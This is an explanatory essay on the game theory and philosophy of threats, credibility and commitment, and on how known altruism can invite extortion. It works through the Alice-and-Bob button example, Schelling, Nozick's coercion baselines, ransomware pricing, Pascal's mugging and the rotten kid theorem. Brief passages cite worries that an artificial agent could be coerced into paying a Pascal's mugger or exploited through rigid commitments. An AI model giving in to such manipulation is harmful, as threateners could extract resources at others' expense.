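# Threats, commitment and exploitability: why a known willingness to sacrifice can invite coercion

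## What a threat is and what makes it believable

A threat is a declared intention to make someone worse off unless that person meets a demand. Robbers, kidnappers, trade unions and nuclear powers all make threats. Since the 1950s economists and political scientists have studied them with game theory, the mathematical analysis of situations in which each party's best choice depends on what the others choose. Philosophers have asked what separates a threat from an offer, and whether it can be right to give in to a threat. The threatener is the person who makes the threat, the target is the person the threatener wants something from, and the hostage is whoever would suffer if the threatener carried it out. The target and the hostage are the same person in a street robbery, but in a kidnapping they are different people, and the threat works only because the target cares what happens to the hostage.

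Kidnapping therefore raises a worry about altruism in general. If an agent is known to make sacrifices for others, it seems that anyone could coerce it by harming those others or threatening to. How serious this worry is depends first on when a target has reason to believe a threat, which is less often than one might expect.

### Alice, Bob and the button

Tobias Baumann's *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives an example. Alice and Bob each own $10,000, and each of them values every dollar equally. Alice has a button that would wipe out everything Bob owns but cost her $500 to press. She threatens to press it unless Bob sends her $1,000.

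A *payoff* is a number for how good an outcome is for a player, counting everything the player cares about. Here it is the money each player holds at the end. Alice first threatens or keeps quiet, then Bob pays or refuses, and finally Alice presses the button or leaves it alone.

| Course of play | Alice ends with | Bob ends with |
|---|---|---|
| Alice makes no threat | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Bob pays, Alice does not press | $11,000 | $9,000 |
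| Bob pays, Alice presses anyway | $10,500 | $0 |
| Bob refuses, Alice does not press | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Bob refuses, Alice presses | $9,500 | $0 |

*Backward induction* solves a game like this by starting from the last move and working back to the first, assuming that each player will do what is best for them at each move and that everyone knows this. If Bob has refused, Alice ends up with $9,500 if she presses the button and $10,000 if she doesn't, so she doesn't press it. If he has paid, pressing would still cost her $500, so she doesn't press it then either. Bob can predict this, so he refuses, because refusing leaves him with $10,000 and paying leaves him with $9,000. Alice can predict his refusal, so if making the threat takes even a little time or loses her any goodwill, she does better not to make it.

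Alice's threat fails even though she can do twenty dollars of damage for every dollar she spends, because once Bob has refused, she has nothing to gain by spending the $500. But the same cost makes it safe for Bob to pay. If pressing the button earned Alice $500, she would press it whether he paid or not, so he would have no reason to pay.

Backward induction is stricter than the usual test for a stable outcome, which is whether it is an equilibrium. *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (Myerson, 2009) defines an *equilibrium*, or Nash equilibrium after the mathematician John Nash, as a prediction of what every player will do in which each player's strategy is the best reply to the others'. Alice and Bob's game has an equilibrium in which he pays. If she plans to press after a refusal, paying is his best reply, and if he pays, she loses nothing by having that plan because she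 never has to act on it. Backward induction rules out this equilibrium because Alice would not actually press after a refusal. Game theorists call an equilibrium "subgame perfect" if it passes this check at every point of the game.

A threat is *credible* when the target has reason to believe that the threatener would carry it out. To make hers credible, Alice needs a *commitment*, a step that Bob can observe and that either binds her later choice or leaves her worse off if she backs down. Suppose she deposits $600 with a third party before speaking to Bob, and loses it if he refuses and she does not press. After a refusal she would have $9,500 if she pressed and $9,400 if she did not, so she would press. Bob keeps $9,000 if he pays and nothing if he refuses, so he pays. Alice recovers her deposit and ends with $11,000, having profited by making one of her own options worse. Any deposit above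 $500 would have worked, and she could have asked for far more than $1,000, because with the deposit in place Bob gains by meeting any demand below $10,000.

### Threats, warnings and promises

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling built his account of bargaining on that paradox. Theorists at the time, following the standard method, treated a game as a single round in which all players choose their complete plans at once, which tends to hide the order of moves and what each player knows when moving. Myerson credits Schelling with using examples to show theorists that they could not leave out these details.

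Schelling defines a threat narrowly, as a statement that one will respond to another party's action by doing something one would plainly prefer not to do when the time came. If the speaker would want to do it anyway, Schelling suggests the word "warning". A householder who tells a trespasser that he will call the police is giving a warning, and one who says that he will shoot is making a threat. Someone who gives a warning may have trouble proving what his interests are, but he does not have to change them to be believed.

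A promise is also a commitment, but it is made to the other party, who can hold the speaker to it or release him from it. People need promises when one side acts last and would gain by cheating. Schelling's example is a kidnapper who wants to release his prisoner but fears the prisoner will inform on him. Both would be better off if the prisoner could bind himself to silence, but he may have no way to do so. Textbooks likewise list the "right" to be sued among a corporation's privileges, because lenders avoid borrowers who cannot be made to repay.

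A promise burdens its maker when it succeeds, because he then has to keep it, while a threat burdens its maker when it fails. Most threats also contain a promise, since the target must believe that compliance will spare him. Schelling observes that a government cannot get hidden spies to give themselves up by threatening relentless pursuit alone. It must also promise immunity to those who come forward.

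### Ways of binding oneself

Alice's deposit works like a device Schelling describes for buying a house. The house is worth $20,000 to the buyer, who makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he won't pay more than $16,000, and forfeits $5,000 if he does. A seller who sees the bet knows that the buyer's limit really has dropped to $16,000. But the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet. Bob could try the same with whoever holds Alice's deposit, who gets nothing if she presses and so has good reason to accept. The device is therefore reliable only to the extent that the third party is hard to reach or unwilling to renegotiate.

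Delegation moves the decision to someone with different instructions or different interests. A board of directors that cannot meet again for months may authorize a buyer's agent to spend up to $16,000. An insurance company can threaten to sue over a road accident more convincingly than a private motorist, because it has a reputation to protect in future accidents. Schelling also mentions giving the power to punish to sadists, who will want to use it.

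The insurance company's position shows how reputation can itself serve as a commitment. A union that bargains with many employers can truthfully say that a concession to one would badly weaken its position with the rest. That commitment holds only if the others will hear of the concession. Schelling also quotes a nineteenth-century history of India on the Bhats and Charans, bards of western India who carried treasure through dangerous country and guaranteed agreements between chiefs. When robbers approached, or a chief broke his word, the bard threatened to gash himself with a dagger and, if that failed, to kill himself or his own child. Bards were known to have carried out such threats, and most people gave way rather than be responsible for the bloodshed. The bard used himself or his family as the hostage against people who had no tie to either beyond the fear of disgrace and guilt.

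A threatener can also remove its own option of backing down. If a driver has accelerated until he can no longer stop, only the other driver can prevent a crash. A small garrison with no line of retreat commits its government to a fight more firmly than a speech does. When no single step of this kind is available, a threatener may divide the threat into a series of smaller ones. A donor country that threatens to end all aid over a misuse of funds may not be believed, because ending it would hurt both sides. It can instead make a small cut for each small misuse, and the first few cuts make the threat of later ones credible.

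The target can forestall a threat by doing the forbidden thing before the threat arrives, making himself impossible to reach, or committing himself first. Schelling stresses that a show of obstinacy is useful only before the threatener has committed himself, because afterwards it just makes the damage certain.

The threatener need not have less to lose than the target. The game theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa had described a plausible threat as one that hurts its victim more than its maker, but Schelling rejects this criterion. A target who believes the commitment compares only what he gets by complying with what he gets by refusing. A man can therefore extract a concession by threatening to smash someone's old car with his own new one.

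The threatener's own losses do matter when threats can go wrong, and Schelling works out how. Suppose Alice binds herself to a lottery instead of certain destruction, so that if Bob refuses, the button goes off with probability π. Bob keeps $9,000 if he pays and an expected $10,000 × (1 − π) if he refuses, so he pays whenever π is greater than 1/10. Schelling's general formula for the smallest sufficient probability is 1/(1 + X), where X is the target's loss from punishment, relative to complying, divided by his gain from defying unpunished. Here X is 9,000/1,000, or 9.

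Now let P be the probability that the threat fails for some unrelated reason: Bob never receives the message, say, or he cares about something other than money. Alice's expected gain is

$1,000 × (1 − P) − $500 × π × P.

If she has committed herself to pressing for certain (π = 1), the threat is worth making only when P is below two-thirds. If π is just above 1/10, the threat is worth making as long as P is below about 95 per cent. A threatener who is unsure of her target therefore has reason to threaten a risk of disaster rather than certain disaster. This result assumes that P does not change with the size of the threat. Schelling calls this assumption somewhat special and points out that a larger threat will succeed more often if targets differ by degrees in how much they can bear.

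### Worse off than what?

Schelling defines a threat partly by what the threatener would rather do. The ordinary definition, a declared intention to make someone worse off unless a demand is met, is broader but doesn't specify what "worse off" is measured against. Payoffs alone don't settle this. Alice and Bob both do better if he pays and she spares him than if he refuses and she presses, just as a shopkeeper and a customer both do better with a sale than without one. Baumann notes that extortion and bargaining over the gains from trade are equivalent in this respect. Hardin, in *Blackmailing for Mutual Good* (1993), makes the same point about ordinary exchange and the kind of blackmail that leaves both parties better off than a refusal would. He also notes that "blackmail" was originally the tribute that English people living near the border paid to Scottish chieftains for safety from raids.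 A chieftain who kept other raiders away was selling a service, while one whose own men were the raiders was practicing extortion, though the cattle he received might have been the same.

Whether a proposal is a threat or an offer depends on the *baseline*, the situation it is compared with. Robert Nozick's article "Coercion" (1969) shaped the modern discussion by proposing two baselines, which Kiener calls statistical and moral in the encyclopedia entry *Coercion*. The statistical baseline is what one would normally expect to happen, and the moral baseline is what morality requires. The two are the same for "your money or your life", because people normally do not shoot those who keep their wallets and morally ought not to.

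The statistical and moral baselines give different answers in one of Nozick's examples. A slave owner beats his slave every morning, whatever the slave has done. One day he says he will skip the next day's beating if, and only if, the slave performs some task. This is an offer by the statistical baseline, since the slave can now escape a beating he would otherwise get. It is a threat by the moral baseline, since nobody should be beating or owning him. When the baselines conflict, Nozick uses whichever course of events the recipient prefers. The slave prefers the moral one, so the owner's proposal counts as a threat.

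Kiener reports that Daniel Lyons objected to giving the recipient's preferences the deciding role, and that David Zimmerman uses the statistical baseline for threats to keep moral judgements out of the definition. *Coercion* (2026), a handout for an ethics course, gives Harry Frankfurt's objection to the statistical baseline: a merchant who raises his prices makes his customers worse off than before, but he has only made them a worse offer.

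One possible baseline, Baumann suggests, is what the proposer would have done if he were simply pursuing his own ends. This works well for the merchant and for Alice, who would never press the button for its own sake, but badly for the slave owner, because if he beats the slave for pleasure, his proposal counts as an offer. Baumann also grants that a law punishing people who fail to help in an emergency would technically count as extortion of the pure egoist, who by default helps nobody.

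A claim that someone has made a threat is incomplete unless it specifies a baseline. The choice of baseline matters to anyone resolved to refuse all threats, who must first be able to recognise one. It also matters to the philosopher David Gauthier, who derives morality from rational agreement and has to settle where the parties stand before they bargain.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the altruistic weight

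Alice could not threaten without a commitment. In the *prisoner's dilemma*, the players lack the power to promise. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect, without seeing the other's choice. The payoffs are as follows, with the row player's first.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player who defects gets 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Each player therefore defects whatever he expects of the other, and mutual defection is the only equilibrium, although both would prefer mutual cooperation. Schelling presents a game with the same structure and remarks that one promise is not enough when the players choose simultaneously, so both have to bind themselves. If the game is played many times, two players who take turns exploiting each other do worse than two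 who always cooperate, because 5 + 0 is less than 3 + 3.

These payoffs describe players who care only about themselves. To describe an altruist, write

total payoff = own payoff + α × the other's payoff.

The *altruistic weight* α is how much the agent values a unit of another's welfare relative to a unit of its own. At α = 0 the agent is selfish, and at α = 1 it is impartial. "The other's payoff" means what the other gets for himself, excluding any concern he feels for the agent, since otherwise the payoffs of two altruists would each depend on the other in an endless loop. In the prisoner's dilemma, an impartial agent cooperates with a cooperator because their combined payoff is then 6 rather than 5, and with a defector because it is then 5 rather than 2.

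Giving weight to the victim's losses also makes a threatener harder to believe. If Alice gives Bob's money a weight of only 0.1, pressing the button costs her $500 plus a tenth of the $10,000 he loses, or $1,500 in all. That is more than her $600 deposit, so the deposit no longer commits her to pressing it.

A threatener looks for something the target cares about. In Schelling's reading of Shakespeare's *Measure for Measure*, Angelo holds a prisoner whom he plans to execute but has no interest in torturing. When the prisoner's sister comes to plead for him, Angelo wants her, and after she refuses him, he threatens to have her brother tortured unless she submits. Torture became useful to Angelo only once she had shown that she cared about her brother and that a threat could reach her.

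## How caring about others gives a threatener something to demand

Suppose Alice's button destroys Carol's savings instead of Bob's. Carol is now the hostage, and Bob is still the target. If Bob is selfish, he has no reason to pay, even if he is certain Alice will press the button. If he cares about Carol, he does have a reason, and a short calculation gives the most he will pay.

Alice demands an amount D. If Bob refuses, she harms Carol by H with probability q, at a cost of c to herself. Bob's altruistic weight is α, so a loss of H to Carol matters to him as much as a loss of αH to himself. Refusing costs him αqH on average, and paying costs him D. He therefore pays when

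αqH > D.

Alice can extract at most just under αqH. Suppose Carol has $10,000, Alice is certain to press, and α is 0.3. Bob will then pay any amount below $3,000. If α is 0, he will pay nothing to protect her. Ordinary robbery still works on a selfish Bob, because he gives his own losses a weight of 1 and would pay almost $10,000 to save $10,000 of his own.

Altruism gives Alice more targets. Bob can lock up his own savings, but if he cares about strangers, he cannot guard them all. The harms also add up, so ten hostages who would each lose H are worth 10αqH to her. She can choose the strangers who are easiest to reach. Similarly, according to *Factors of extortion scenarios*, threateners looking for a target will pick the one they think most vulnerable.

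This calculation ignores any concern Bob has for Alice. If he gives her the same weight as Carol, handing over D costs him only (1 − α)D, because Alice gains what he loses. Refusing costs him an extra αqc, because she would bear the cost of pressing. The most she can extract is then αq(H + c)/(1 − α). With α = 0.5, q = 1, H = 100 and c = 20, that is 120 instead of 50. A fully impartial Bob would hand over everything he had.

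Bob might also have had a better use for the money. Suppose he is impartial, gives Alice's gain no weight, and would otherwise spend each dollar on something that does others five dollars' worth of good. He will then pay her at most a fifth of qH. An altruist with good causes to fund can therefore be harder to extort than one without. To keep the arithmetic simple, the targets below give the threatener's gain no weight and would otherwise keep the money for themselves.

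### Hidden and revealed altruism

Alice can set her demand just under αqH only if she knows α. An example with invented numbers can separate the effects of caring about others from the effects of letting a threatener see that concern.

A threatener faces many targets, each with a hostage. H is 100, c is 20 and q is 1, and the targets' altruistic weights are spread evenly from 0 to 1. He has already committed to carrying out the threat against anyone who refuses.

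Suppose first that he cannot tell the targets apart, so he demands the same D from all of them. A target pays if 100α is greater than D. A fraction D/100 of them therefore refuse, which costs him 20 each time, and the rest pay. On average he earns

D × (1 − D/100) − 20 × D/100 = 0.8D − D²/100.

The slope of this expression is 0.8 − D/50, which is zero at D = 40, so 40 is his best demand. 60% of targets pay it, so he collects an average of 24 per threat. Harming the hostages of the other 40% costs him an average of 8 per threat, which leaves him a net gain of 16.

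Now suppose he knows each target's α. He demands just under 100α from each, and they all pay. Since α averages 0.5, the average payment is 50. He harms nobody, so he never bears the cost of 20.

| | Altruism hidden | Altruism known |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | 40 from everyone | just under 100α from each |
| Targets who pay | 60% | all |
| Hostages harmed | 40% | none |
| Average payment per threat | 24 | 50 |
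| Threatener's average earnings | 16 | 50 |

A target with an α of 0.9 pays 40 if the threatener doesn't know his α and almost 90 if the threatener does. Every other target with an α above 0.4 also pays more when the threatener knows it. A target with an α of 0.2 refuses the demand for 40, and the harm to his hostage is then as bad for him as losing 20. If the threatener knows his α, the target pays just under 20 instead, and the hostage is unhurt. The target has less money than if he had refused but is no worse off by his own reckoning.

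Once someone has made a threat, then, the hostage is better off if the threatener knows how much the target cares. But that knowledge also makes a threat about three times as profitable, which affects whether he makes one at all. Suppose each threat costs him 30 to prepare. If he doesn't know each target's α, he would lose 14 per threat, so he makes none. If he does know it, he threatens the 70% of targets with an α above 0.3 and makes an average profit of 35 per threat. No hostage suffers the threatened harm in either case, but if he has to seize hostages first, as a kidnapper does, the seizure is itself a harm, and he commits it far more often when he knows α.

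If he knows that every target is selfish, no threat is worth making, because he would collect nothing and have to spend 20 on each refusal. Selfish people can also protect altruists if he cannot tell the two apart. Suppose a fraction s of the targets have an α of exactly 0 and the others range from 0 to 1 as before. The selfish refuse any demand, so his best demand is still 40, and he now earns 16 × (1 − s) − 20 × s on average. This is negative when s exceeds four-ninths, so if more than about 44% of the targets are selfish, he leaves all of them alone, including the most devoted altruists.

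If the weights range evenly from 0 to 1, the best single demand is q(H − c)/2, which earns q(H − c)²/(4H). Both amounts increase with q, so this threatener wants his targets to be certain that he will act. Alice did better with a small risk of disaster in the earlier example because she wanted a fixed $1,000, and a small risk was enough to get it.

Ransomware criminals, who encrypt a victim's files and then offer to sell the key, face a similar pricing problem. *An economic analysis of ransomware and its welfare consequences* (Hernandez-Castro, Cartwright and Cartwright, 2020) treats the criminal as a monopolist, the only seller of a key that each victim values differently. A criminal who infects computers at random knows little about their owners and sets one ransom for all of them. One who targets a particular university or health trust probably has a better idea of how much it would pay.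 The victims are paying to recover their own files rather than out of altruism, but their willingness to pay has the same role in the pricing problem as αqH.

Hernandez-Castro and colleagues count a ransomware victim's loss as the ransom if he pays and as the value he puts on his files if he doesn't. On this measure, victims lose most when the criminal charges each of them the full amount that victim is willing to pay. The targets in the illustration also lose more when the threatener knows their altruism, an average of 50 compared with 32 when it is hidden. But the hostages' losses must also be counted, because a target who refuses leaves most of the loss to someone else, while a ransomware victim who refuses loses his own files. Hostages suffer an average harm of 40 when the targets' altruism is hidden and none when it is known.

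Hernandez-Castro and colleagues surveyed 149 people at the University of Kent about how they valued their files. They estimated a loss of about £150 per victim under the strategies criminals were then using, and about £250 if criminals improved them, which would also roughly double the profits. They don't claim that the sample represents the population, and the questions were hypothetical, but the estimates suggest that criminals could have been collecting much more money.

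### If the threatener cannot commit

*Threats Without Binding Commitment* (Shavell and Spier, 2002) studies a threatener who cannot commit to carrying out his threat if the target refuses, or to holding back if the target pays. If carrying out the threat would leave him worse off, he can extract no money, just as Alice could not without her deposit. The target's altruism doesn't change this, because a target who expects him to back down sets q to zero, which makes αqH zero for any α.

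Shavell and Spier find that when a threatener would gain by carrying out his threat, it may succeed, depending on whether he can make the threat again after being paid. They assume that he can carry it out only once, so if he hopes to collect again, he has a reason not to carry it out.

A commitment also has to be of the right kind. *Commitment and Extortion* (Harrenstein, Brandt and Fischer, 2007) shows this with a small game in which the target chooses a row and the threatener a column. Each cell lists the target's payoff first.

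| | Threatener plays left | Threatener plays right |
|---|---|---|
| **Target plays top** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Target plays bottom** | 1, 3 | 3, 1 |

Left is better for the threatener whatever the target does. The target knows this, so the target plays top and each of them gets 2. The threatener gains nothing by binding himself to left, which the target expects anyway. If he binds himself to right, the target switches to bottom and the threatener gets only 1. He does better by binding himself to play right if the target plays top and left if the target plays bottom. The target then gets 0 from top and 1 from bottom, so the target plays bottom and the threatener gets 3.

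The threatener never has to play right in this game. Harrenstein and colleagues assume that commitments are absolutely binding and that both players know all the payoffs. The threatener with hidden targets doesn't know all the payoffs, so he misjudges four targets in ten and loses out each time.

A threatener can make a threat that would hurt him to carry out believable without binding himself to it. Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst of nuclear strategy, listed four techniques for making threats believable in a 1959 lecture, *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, which RAND later published (Ellsberg 1968). Two of them, irrevocable commitment and putting up a forfeit, work like the devices Schelling describes. The others are to leave the target unsure what it would be rational for the threatener to do, and to appear irrational, or actually be irrational, as Ellsberg thought Hitler was. A target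 who thinks there is an even chance that the threatener is mad enough to carry out the threat puts q at one half, and will pay half as much as he would to stop a certain harm.

A target who doubts that the threatener will spare the hostage after being paid will also pay less. Let r be the probability that he harms the hostage even after the target has paid. Paying then reduces the expected harm by only (q − r)H, so the most he can extract is α(q − r)H. Hernandez-Castro and colleagues cite survey estimates that about two-thirds of the victims who paid the ransom for Cryptolocker, a ransomware program discovered in 2013, got their files back. If kidnappers had the same record and were certain to harm the hostage if refused (q = 1), r would be one-third, and a target who knew this would pay at most two-thirds of αH.

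### Preparation and retaliation

Ransomware is cheap to use against many people. Hernandez-Castro and colleagues assume that an attack costs almost nothing and that the criminal is unlikely to be caught. A kidnapper, by contrast, has to find, seize and guard a hostage, and risks prison throughout. In the illustration, a threatener who cannot see his targets' altruism gives up once preparing a threat costs him more than 16. One who can see it still has targets worth threatening at any cost below 100, although the number falls as the cost rises.

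The target may also be able to retaliate. In an example from *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Bob also has a button, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own. If he is certain to press it whenever she presses hers, carrying out her threat costs her $2,500 instead of $500. Her $600 deposit is then too small to commit her.

Retaliation can hurt Bob if Alice manages to commit herself anyway. With Carol as the hostage and α at 0.3, it raises the cost of refusing from $3,000 to $4,000, because Bob also loses $1,000 by pressing his own button. Alice can therefore demand a third more. Retaliation that cost Bob nothing would not have this drawback.

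How much retaliation helps depends on whether the threatener knows how altruistic each target is. Suppose targets can impose an extra cost of 30 on the threatener at no cost to themselves, so that c rises from 20 to 50. If altruism is hidden, his best demand falls from 40 to 25, he harms 25% of hostages instead of 40%, and he earns 6.25 per threat instead of 16. If he knows each target's α, retaliation changes nothing as long as his commitment holds, because everyone pays and there is never anything to retaliate against. A known altruist can therefore use retaliation only to make the commitment harder for the threatener to arrange.

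### Targets who expect more threats

So far, each target has decided as if no one would ever threaten him again. But a payment can encourage others to try the same thing, and *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that giving in to a demand for $10,000 may therefore cost much more than $10,000.

Suppose that each payment brings another identical demand with probability p, while a refusal brings none. A target who always pays will spend D/(1 − p) on average, so he pays only if D is less than (1 − p)αqH. If p is one half, a target with an α of 0.8 will pay up to 40 per demand in the illustration, instead of 80. He now pays twice on average, so threateners can still take a total of 80 from him. But his foresight helps him if threats cost money to prepare, because a threatener who spends 50 on preparation would profit from a payment of 80 but lose money on a payment of 40. A target might do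 better to commit himself in advance to refusing, if threateners learn of this before they commit themselves.

A hostage may also matter to several people at once. *Factors of extortion scenarios* considers a threatener who makes demands of a whole group with the same values. Each member is tempted to hold back and let the others meet the demand, and also has to worry that complying will be useless because the threatener may act if anyone refuses. Both considerations make each member less willing to comply. The post raises the possibility, without much confidence, that splitting a single target into many could be a defence. A threatener who can deal with the members one at a time avoids the problem.

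Deciding case by case at least lets a target change course when someone takes advantage of him. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) warn in their survey *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that an agent may commit itself to an inflexible way of cooperating, which others exploit by adapting to it. Their example is Red Lobster, an American restaurant chain whose bankruptcy some people blamed on its "Endless Shrimp" offer.

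The diners at Red Lobster ate what the restaurant had bound itself to serve and threatened nobody, so the example illustrates a risk of fixed generosity more than extortion. A threatener could exploit a fixed rule too. If someone has publicly committed to always pay up to a certain sum to save a life, a threatener knows what to demand without estimating α. Hammond and colleagues add that the ability to commit, used carefully, generally makes an agent stronger, and that an agent can use commitments to defend against threats as well as to make them. Their warning is about commitments that leave no room to respond to exploitation, not about cooperative agents in general.

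### Tiny probabilities and enormous harms

Because αqH is a product, a threatener whom hardly anyone believes can try to make up for a small q by naming a huge H. Eliezer Yudkowsky's (2007) blog post *Pascal's Mugging*, which gave the problem its name, describes a stranger who asks for five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers from outside our world to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. In this notation for very large numbers, 3↑↑3 is about 7.6 trillion, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of threes, each the exponent of the one below, about 7.6 trillion levels high. The number with four arrows is far larger still.

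Yudkowsky argues that some respectable rules for assigning probabilities don't give so absurd a claim a low enough probability to offset the number of victims. One of them, Solomonoff induction, halves the probability of a hypothesis for every extra bit in the shortest computer program that describes it. A very short program can describe 3↑↑↑↑3, so the probability falls far more slowly than the number of victims rises. An agent that multiplied the probability by the number of victims would pay even if its altruistic weight α were cut to a millionth, and would refuse only if α were exactly 0.

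Yudkowsky presents the case as an unsolved problem, not as a recommendation to pay, and worries that an artificial agent built to follow such a rule would simply pay. Some readers replied that the stranger is as likely to kill the people if he gets the five dollars as if he doesn't, which in the notation above means that q and r are equal. Another reader answered that people keep their word somewhat more often than chance would predict, and that with an H this large the slightest difference between q and r is enough to favor paying. One reader also pointed out that a threatener who can invent any number has a strong incentive to exaggerate. That makes large claims less believable, but it defeats the mugging only if their credibility falls at least as fast as the claimed harm grows.

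*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009), the best-known version, is a dialogue between the philosopher Blaise Pascal and a mugger who has forgotten his gun. Since the mugger can't threaten to shoot, he makes promises. Pascal puts the chance that a stranger will keep his word at one in a thousand, so the mugger offers to return 2,000 times what is in Pascal's wallet. Pascal refuses because he finds the promise less believable as the sum rises. He thinks a payment of 20,000 livres is much less likely than a smaller one, and he doubts that the mugger has that much money.

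The mugger then claims to have magic powers, which would remove any limit on what he could deliver. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has these powers and will keep his promise at one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days for the wallet, which is worth one happy day to Pascal. Multiplying the chance by the reward gives 100 happy days, 99 more than the wallet is worth, so Pascal hands it over.

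The mugger offers the happy days to Pascal himself, so even an entirely selfish person could fall for this mugging. He mentions some orphans who would benefit, but only after he has done the calculation. The dialogue depends on Pascal's statement that his utility, the measure of how good outcomes are for him, has no upper limit. Altruism makes such a limit harder to defend, because there can always be more hostages. A forum post, *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* (2010), notes that a prior commitment to ignore blackmail would deal with the threat against the simulated people but not with Bostrom's version, in which the mugger offers a reward.

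The mugger doesn't need magic either. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021), he asks for a pint of beer and relies on the tiny chance that an everyday act will affect the whole future of humanity. Bostrom's mugger claims to come from the Seventh Dimension, which Pascal can dismiss more easily than he can deny that humanity may have a long future.

One reply is to put a ceiling on utility. If Pascal's utility could never rise by more than some amount B, the offer would be worth at most B divided by 10 quadrillion, so he would keep his wallet under any ceiling below 10 quadrillion happy days. If an altruist similarly put a ceiling on how much the total harm to hostages could matter, that would limit what a threatener gains by adding more hostages. The ceiling would not protect against an ordinary kidnapper with one hostage and a believable threat, because the kidnapper's demand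 falls well below any plausible ceiling.

The ceiling has a drawback, which Beckstead and Thomas (2020) describe in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*. They argue that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects has at least one of three unpalatable features. A reckless theory recommends risking arbitrarily great gains at arbitrarily long odds for the sake of something enormous, as Pascal's does. A timid theory recommends passing up arbitrarily great gains to prevent a tiny increase in risk. Any other theory has to deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

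A theory that puts a ceiling on concern is timid, in that it can reject a much larger gain to avoid a tiny risk. Suppose Bob's concern levels off at around a million hostages, and he can either save a million for certain or save a billion with a probability of 99.999%. He chooses the million, because the extra 999 million lives count for almost nothing to him. People may accept such a limit on how much their own happiness can matter to them, but it is harder to accept for hostages, since the billionth one to die loses as much as the first.

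## When being known as an altruist helps and when it costs

Someone can use threats to demand sacrifices from a known altruist, but most people who learn that someone is an altruist don't intend to threaten them. They are children, employees, neighbours or business partners who adjust their behaviour to what they expect the altruist to do. Economists have studied these adjustments since the 1970s, and in some of their models the altruist gains from being known as one.

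### The selfish child and the generous parent

In 1974 the economist Gary Becker argued that a parent's generosity can lead even a selfish child to act in the whole family's interest. He called this the rotten kid theorem. Bergstrom (2005), in *The Rotten Kid Theorem*, sets out the argument in two stages. First, everyone in the family chooses actions that determine what each of them earns. Then the parent, who cares about all of them, gives money to the others.

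Suppose a parent earns 90 and a child earns 30 (the numbers are invented). The parent wants the child to end up with a third of whatever the family has, so she gives him 10 and he ends up with 40. Before she gives him the money, he can take one of three actions that change what they earn.

| Child's action | Parent earns | Child earns | Family total | Gift | Child ends with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
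| None | 90 | 30 | 120 | 10 | 40 |
| Gains 6, costs the parent 15 | 75 | 36 | 111 | 1 | 37 |
| Gives up 6, earns the parent 15 | 105 | 24 | 129 | 19 | 43 |
| Gains 12, costs the parent 15 | 75 | 42 | 117 | 0 | 42 |

If the child takes 6 at the parent's expense, she cuts her gift to him by 9, so he ends up with 3 less than if he had done nothing. If he gives up 6 for her benefit, he ends up with 3 more. He cares only about his own money, but he always ends up with a third of the total, so he wants the total to be as large as possible.

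In the last row, the child gains by making the family poorer. His third of 117 would be 39, but he already has 42 and the parent can't take the difference back. The theorem therefore requires that the parent be rich enough to keep giving no matter what the child does. It also requires that the child's share grow with the family's income.

The parent must also act last. If she hands over the 10 at the start, the child who takes 6 at her expense ends up with 46 and has no financial reason to hold back. Dijkstra (2002), in *Samaritan vs. Rotten Kid*, credits the economist Jack Hirshleifer with first pointing this out. Hirshleifer's example was King Lear, who gives everything to his daughters and then has nothing left to reward them with.

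A parent who acts last can also protect one child from another. Collins's *Rotten kids and altruism* describes Becker's argument that if a rotten child hurts a sibling, the parent will redirect money to the sibling, leaving the rotten child worse off. Suppose a family has 120, of which the parent keeps half and a brother and sister get a quarter each. If the brother destroys 20 of his sister's money, the total falls to 100 and his own share falls from 30 to 25, so carrying out a threat against his sister would cost him 5. If the parent paid him to leave his sister alone, she could deduct the payment from her next gift to him. The parent's concern for the sister gives the brother a way to threaten the parent, but he gains nothing by using it as long as he depends on the parent's gifts.

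Bergstrom cautions that the theorem fails in models that are even slightly more realistic. It generally fails if children care about what they do as well as what they can buy. A child who enjoys leisure, and enjoys money more when he has time to spend it, can get a larger gift by working too little. The theorem can also fail when people choose between spending now and saving, or face all-or-nothing decisions such as whether to move house.

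The most general condition under which the theorem holds is that each child's utility take the form

A × (money the child spends) + B,

where A and B can depend on what everyone in the family does, and A must be the same for every child. An extra dollar then does each child the same amount of good, and no child can change that by his own behaviour. Without this condition, a child may gain from an action that lowers the family's income but makes it cheaper for the parent to benefit him than to benefit his sister.

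Bergstrom describes a parallel debate in biology. Richard Alexander argued that natural selection favours offspring who maximise the family's reproductive success, and Richard Dawkins replied that offspring value a sibling's reproductive success at only half their own. In a later genetic model, one gene controls how an animal behaves when young and another how it behaves as a parent. The young tend to serve the parent's genetic interest if the two genes are usually inherited together. If the genes are often inherited separately, some offspring can, in equilibrium, "blackmail" their parents into giving them more than is best for the family's reproduction.

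### The Samaritan's dilemma

In 1975 the economist James Buchanan described what he called the Samaritan's dilemma, in which someone known to help the needy may give them a reason to remain in need.

The payoffs in this illustration are invented. A recipient can work or stay idle. Working brings in one income but takes effort that lowers his payoff by 8. A Samaritan can give him an income of the same size, which lowers her own payoff by 5. One income from either source is worth 20 to him, and a second adds only 6. The Samaritan's altruistic weight α is 0.5, so her total payoff is half of his payoff, minus 5 if she gives. Each cell lists her total payoff first and his payoff second.

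| | Recipient works | Recipient stays idle |
|---|---|---|
| **Samaritan gives nothing** | 6, 12 | 0, 0 |
| **Samaritan gives** | 4, 18 | 5, 20 |

Suppose the recipient moves first. If he works, the altruist gives nothing, because her payoff is then 6 rather than 4, and he ends up with 12. If he stays idle, she gives, because her payoff is then 5 rather than 0, and he ends up with 20. So he stays idle, making no threat and needing no commitment. He in effect holds his own welfare hostage, and she gives to relieve a need that he could have met himself.

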